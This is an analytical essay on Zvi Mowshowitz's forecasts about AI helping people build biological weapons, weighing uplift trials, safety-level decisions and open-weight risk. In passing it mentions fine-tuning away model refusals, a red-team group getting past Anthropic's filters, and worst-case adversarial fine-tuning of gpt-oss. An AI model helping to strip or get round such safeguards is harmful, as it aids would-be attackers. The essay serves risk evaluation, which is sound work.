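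His proposal for a sample of 100 is unclear, because the study already had 100 participants. He may have misread it. He may also have meant 100 experts and 100 students, which would put 50 people in each arm and lower the smallest detectable effect to 0.50 standard deviations, or 100 people in each arm, which would lower it to 0.35 but require 400 people. Fees would not be the main obstacle, since 200 experts would cost about $100,000 for a five-hour session at the $100 an hour that Walsh says OpenAI pays them. But assigning an OpenAI employee to each of 400 participants would take 2,000 hours of staff time. Every trial also exposes more people to dangerous information, which is one reason OpenAI kept this one small.

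Adding the employee would also change the question to what GPT-4 can do with first-rate help, which few attackers will have. That is sensible to measure if the aim is to find an upper limit, or to predict what ordinary users will manage once good technique has spread.

### Does 0.88 points matter?

Suppose that the gain is real. It might still make no practical difference, and a larger sample would not settle this.

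Only a score of 10 represents success at a stage, and outside the ideation task very few people scored even 9. Lower scores are hard to interpret because, as Walsh noted, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. An average gain of 0.88 could therefore mean that everyone wrote slightly better answers, or that a few people avoided an early mistake and so got credit for the later steps. The second would be more worrying, since, as Marcus stressed, it takes only one capable attacker. OpenAI itself noted that the gain in completeness could arise because language models write at length, while people searching the web do not always write down everything they find.

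A commenter under *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* raised a more basic doubt. Expert knowledge seemed to help little with the tasks, which is odd if they measure the ability to make a weapon. The scores may not capture what experts know, or the relevant knowledge may be too specialised for a general biology PhD to include. OpenAI warned against comparing experts with students, because its students were older and better educated than it had expected. Even so, if a doctorate barely raises the score, it is difficult to say how much a gain of 0.88 points matters.

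OpenAI's staff were also surprised by how much dangerous material people could find without any AI. Since bioterrorism is still rare, they thought the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as microbiology. Their view lends some support to 1a3orn's blocker principle, and it comes from a company that had just reported a possible uplift. Peppin and colleagues added that they knew of no study measuring how better access to information affects the later stages. Mowshowitz did not discuss the bottleneck in his comments on OpenAI's study, and his statistical objections do not bear on it, because they concern only whether GPT-4 improved people's answers.

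## His view of misuse risk, and the trials of stronger models

Mowshowitz responded to the null results of 2024 by pointing to future models. He had already made a more specific forecast in "AI #37", where he wrote that he expected "GPT-5-level systems, if released with zero precautions", to pose a serious biological threat, and that open-sourcing a model is effectively the same as releasing it without precautions. He also found it plausible that some of Anthropic's internal versions of Claude had been dangerous, but noted that the company had not proved it.

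GPT-5 was almost two years away, and he did not define "serious". The forecast is also conditional, so it has not failed if a company guards a strong model well and nobody comes to harm. Four questions therefore need separate answers: how much an unguarded model helps, what safeguards achieve, what open release changes, and whether anyone has been hurt.

### His case against open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer tighten a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. Mowshowitz therefore concluded that a valid test must cover both the released model and "any possible (not too relatively expensive) modification thereof", since the developer is in effect releasing those versions too.

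The qualification about expense matters because almost anyone could afford a $200 modification, like the one in the 2023 hackathon, but few could afford one that costs $50 million. He gave no figure, and any figure would have to fall over time as computing gets cheaper and people share their methods.

He saw "much value in open source in the past" and opposed it only for sufficiently advanced models. He took the same line on legislation in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), arguing that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. "Pick at most one, sir," he wrote. His argument holds if controlling the model is the only way to control the risk, which is not quite true for biology, since a law could also require screening of DNA orders.

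### Where biology ranks among his worries

In Mowshowitz's 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked him how to divide effort between misaligned AI, misuse and wider social problems. Mowshowitz rejected the idea of dividing it by percentages and wanted far more spent on all three. But he thought one more dollar would do more good on "our long-term problems", by which he seems to have meant mainly keeping control of much more capable AI.

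He said so many people talk about biological weapons because officials can understand a terrorist or a rival state misusing a tool, while alignment is hard to grasp even for those who study it full time. He did not think the biological threat was a pretext, and said it could arrive "relatively soon". But he judged work on near-term problems partly by whether it builds habits and precedents that would help with larger problems later.

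This gives him a reason to welcome evidence of biological danger, since such evidence might lead to rules he wants on other grounds. That doesn't show that he misreads the evidence, and he had accepted RAND's null result readily enough.

People who share his priorities can still disagree about open models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, accepts that releasing models at the capability level then under discussion would cause many deaths and have uncertain benefits. It still advises people focused on existential risks not to campaign against those releases, but says that releasing more capable models would do net harm.

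### Materials, skill and motive

The main objection to Mowshowitz's forecast is still 1a3orn's, that attackers may be held back more by a lack of materials, laboratory skill or motive than by a lack of information. Even BlueDot Impact's alarmed *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* says that making and releasing a pandemic pathogen is still difficult and that few people have both the ability and the motive, though it predicts that the difficulty will fall as AI improves.

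Few people are motivated to attempt a biological attack, which lowers the risk, but uplift can still do harm. Suppose someone seriously attempts a pandemic attack once a decade and succeeds 1% of the time. If AI doubles the success rate, we should expect one successful attack every 500 years instead of every 1,000. COVID-19 killed an estimated 27 million people, according to BlueDot Impact. If each attack killed as many, the doubling would add 27,000 expected deaths a year. These inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them.

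The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* (2025) notes that AI with expertise in virology could also speed up the prevention of infectious disease. This is a good argument against removing such abilities from every model, but a weaker one against checking who gets access, which the newsletter also discusses, because a vaccine laboratory can pass an identity check.

### Tests and plans

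The newsletter reports on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems that are hard to solve by searching the web. OpenAI's model o3 answered 43.8% correctly, against an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. It also beat 94% of the virologists on questions chosen from their own specialities. This is strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat textbooks. But the comparison measures capability rather than uplift, because nobody in it used a model to do anything.

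Anthropic measured uplift more directly before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4.

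Every participant still made critical errors. The estimate is also imprecise. Anthropic reports the averages, 25% and 63%, as plus or minus 13 points each without explaining what that range represents. If it is a standard deviation, the most favourable reading, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two averages runs from about 1.7 to 3.8.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk would be acceptable if uplift was no more than 2.8 times, so Opus 4 passed. But the company thought the result was too close to the limit to rely on. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that includes filters aimed at biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background.

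Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a larger effect on computer-based problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions for two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience mostly did one long task each, with or without models. Participants with access could combine several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

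The novices' accuracy rose from roughly 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. They beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests people will get more out of even these models with practice, as Mowshowitz warned in 2023.

His forecast about capability has done well. In July 2025, three weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI decided to treat its new product ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the product's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly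 on one hard biology test, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, but did about as well as o3 on some others.

### What he made of the newer results

Mowshowitz reviewed Opus 4 within days of its release. He praised Anthropic for acting before it had proof, and wrote: "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in." He thought Anthropic would probably conclude that it did not need ASL-3 "quite yet", and said this would show the system working as designed. He wrote of the test results as a whole that "we are starting to enter the danger zone".

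He also caught a flaw in the uplift trial. Anthropic's criterion for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift, but five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. The flaw goes further than he said, because Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8 (presumably 80 percentage points), would have required a score of 105%. No model could have met either criterion unless the control group scored 20% or less.

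He did not complain about the size of the trial, although its groups were less than half as large as those in OpenAI's 2024 study. In both cases he treated an uncertain positive result as a warning. But his reasoning was better in 2025, because he asked what a company can rule out and so did not have to insist that the improvement was real.

A drawback of the new rule is that a company following it will adopt precautions for almost any model it tests only in small trials, because such trials can rule out very little. The company would need much larger trials to justify relaxing those precautions.

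He followed these decisions closely in his later reviews. In *GPT Agent Is Standing By* he reproduced OpenAI's explanation of its precautionary rating. In *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* he called the decision to keep that model at ASL-3 "non-trivial". In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, from February 2026, he agreed with keeping the next model at the same level but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. This criticism covered several kinds of catastrophic risk, not only biology. Between 2023 and 2025 he went from expecting danger at a later level of capability to thinking that models were beginning to reach that level.

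### Novices in a real laboratory

The trial closest to his 2023 sketch is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without their safety filters. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

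| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Five people without AI and four with it succeeded at the core tasks, which were the main outcome. The difference in cell culture was not quite statistically significant among all participants (p = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended regularly (p = 0.025).

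So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

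The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The measured benefit was 4.16 times on exam-like problems, 2.53 times on written plans and about 1.4 times in laboratory work. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the benefit was smaller on more practical tasks, as we would expect if information is only part of the difficulty. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

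Mowshowitz could fairly object to parts of the design. His sketch gave groups a budget and an Anthropic engineer to help them, while these participants worked alone after four hours of training. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded an image to the model, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. On the other hand, the participants had a stocked laboratory, while a real attacker would have to acquire materials.

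GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the trial, says we don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. It proposes running them about every six months.

### Is laboratory skill overrated?

Brent and McKelvey disagree that such evidence is reassuring. Their RAND paper of December 2025 argues that safety assessments put too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also tested three models from 2024 in conversations about a demanding virology task. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

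Nobody carried out the instructions, and the study, like the 2023 hackathon, had no control group. A determined person like the bomber may persist where a paid volunteer gives up. But making an explosive takes different skills from growing a virus, and his was one success picked from an unknown number of attempts.

The laboratory trial supports them on one point. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to depend on training from a mentor. This is evidence that tacit knowledge matters less, at least for that task, but also that AI matters less, because these people managed without it.

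Others argue that trials should test experts instead of novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. Anthropic has since tested people with doctorates in biology. In 2026 it reported that those using its models scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, though no plan was fully workable. Experts already have much of the lab skill that novices lack, so better information may help them more. A wet-lab trial with experts would test this.

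### Safeguards and open models

In his forecast, Mowshowitz assumes that precautions make a substantial difference. The trials of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence on this, because none of them compared versions of the same model with and without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but most of them never used Opus 4, which had the strictest protections.

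Mowshowitz did not think those protections would stop a determined expert. He said they were meant to make misuse more difficult and easier to detect. An attack takes many steps, and if each carries some chance of detection, the overall chance rises with every step. With a 20% chance of detection at each of ten steps, for example, only 11% of attackers would finish unnoticed. He worried that the defences were not robust, but guessed that they would probably hold for now.

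He also reported that FAR AI, a safety research group, got past Anthropic's filters in a six-hour test. A commenter pointed out that this attack concerned chemical weapons, while the strongest filters covered only biological ones. The test is therefore weak evidence about biological weapons.

An open model offers no such chances of detection. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, after running something close to the test that Mowshowitz had demanded. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, using tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it access to the web. The resulting model still did worse than o3. OpenAI's safety report, *gpt-oss*, concluded that the model had not reached the High level in biology.

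This is the best evidence against the open-weight part of his forecast, and it came from a method he should accept. METR, an outside group, examined that method in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) but did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. The result covers only one model at one time. The model did worse than o3, but that is only mildly reassuring because o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

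Not every developer will be so careful. After the release of Opus 4, Lawfare warned that other companies would soon build models as risky and that nothing required them to take the same precautions. BlueDot Impact reports that Chinese models, many of which are open, have comparable abilities but comply with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Repeating OpenAI's test on the strongest open models of 2026 would give much more direct evidence about his forecast than testing gpt-oss did.

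### From uplift to harm

None of these studies documents an attack, and higher scores need not lead to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They thought a human-caused outbreak would then be about twice as likely. If laboratory skill were the only obstacle, we might expect the increase to be closer to fivefold, so the forecasters apparently gave considerable weight to materials, motive and defences.

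Mowshowitz forecast a serious threat without predicting an attack by a certain date, so the absence of an attack does not refute him. That absence is also weak evidence that the threat is small. In the earlier example, AI doubled the risk from one successful attack every 1,000 years to one every 500. Three years without an attack would be 99.7% likely at the lower rate and 99.4% likely at the higher one, so we would learn almost nothing about who was right by waiting to see whether anyone attacks.
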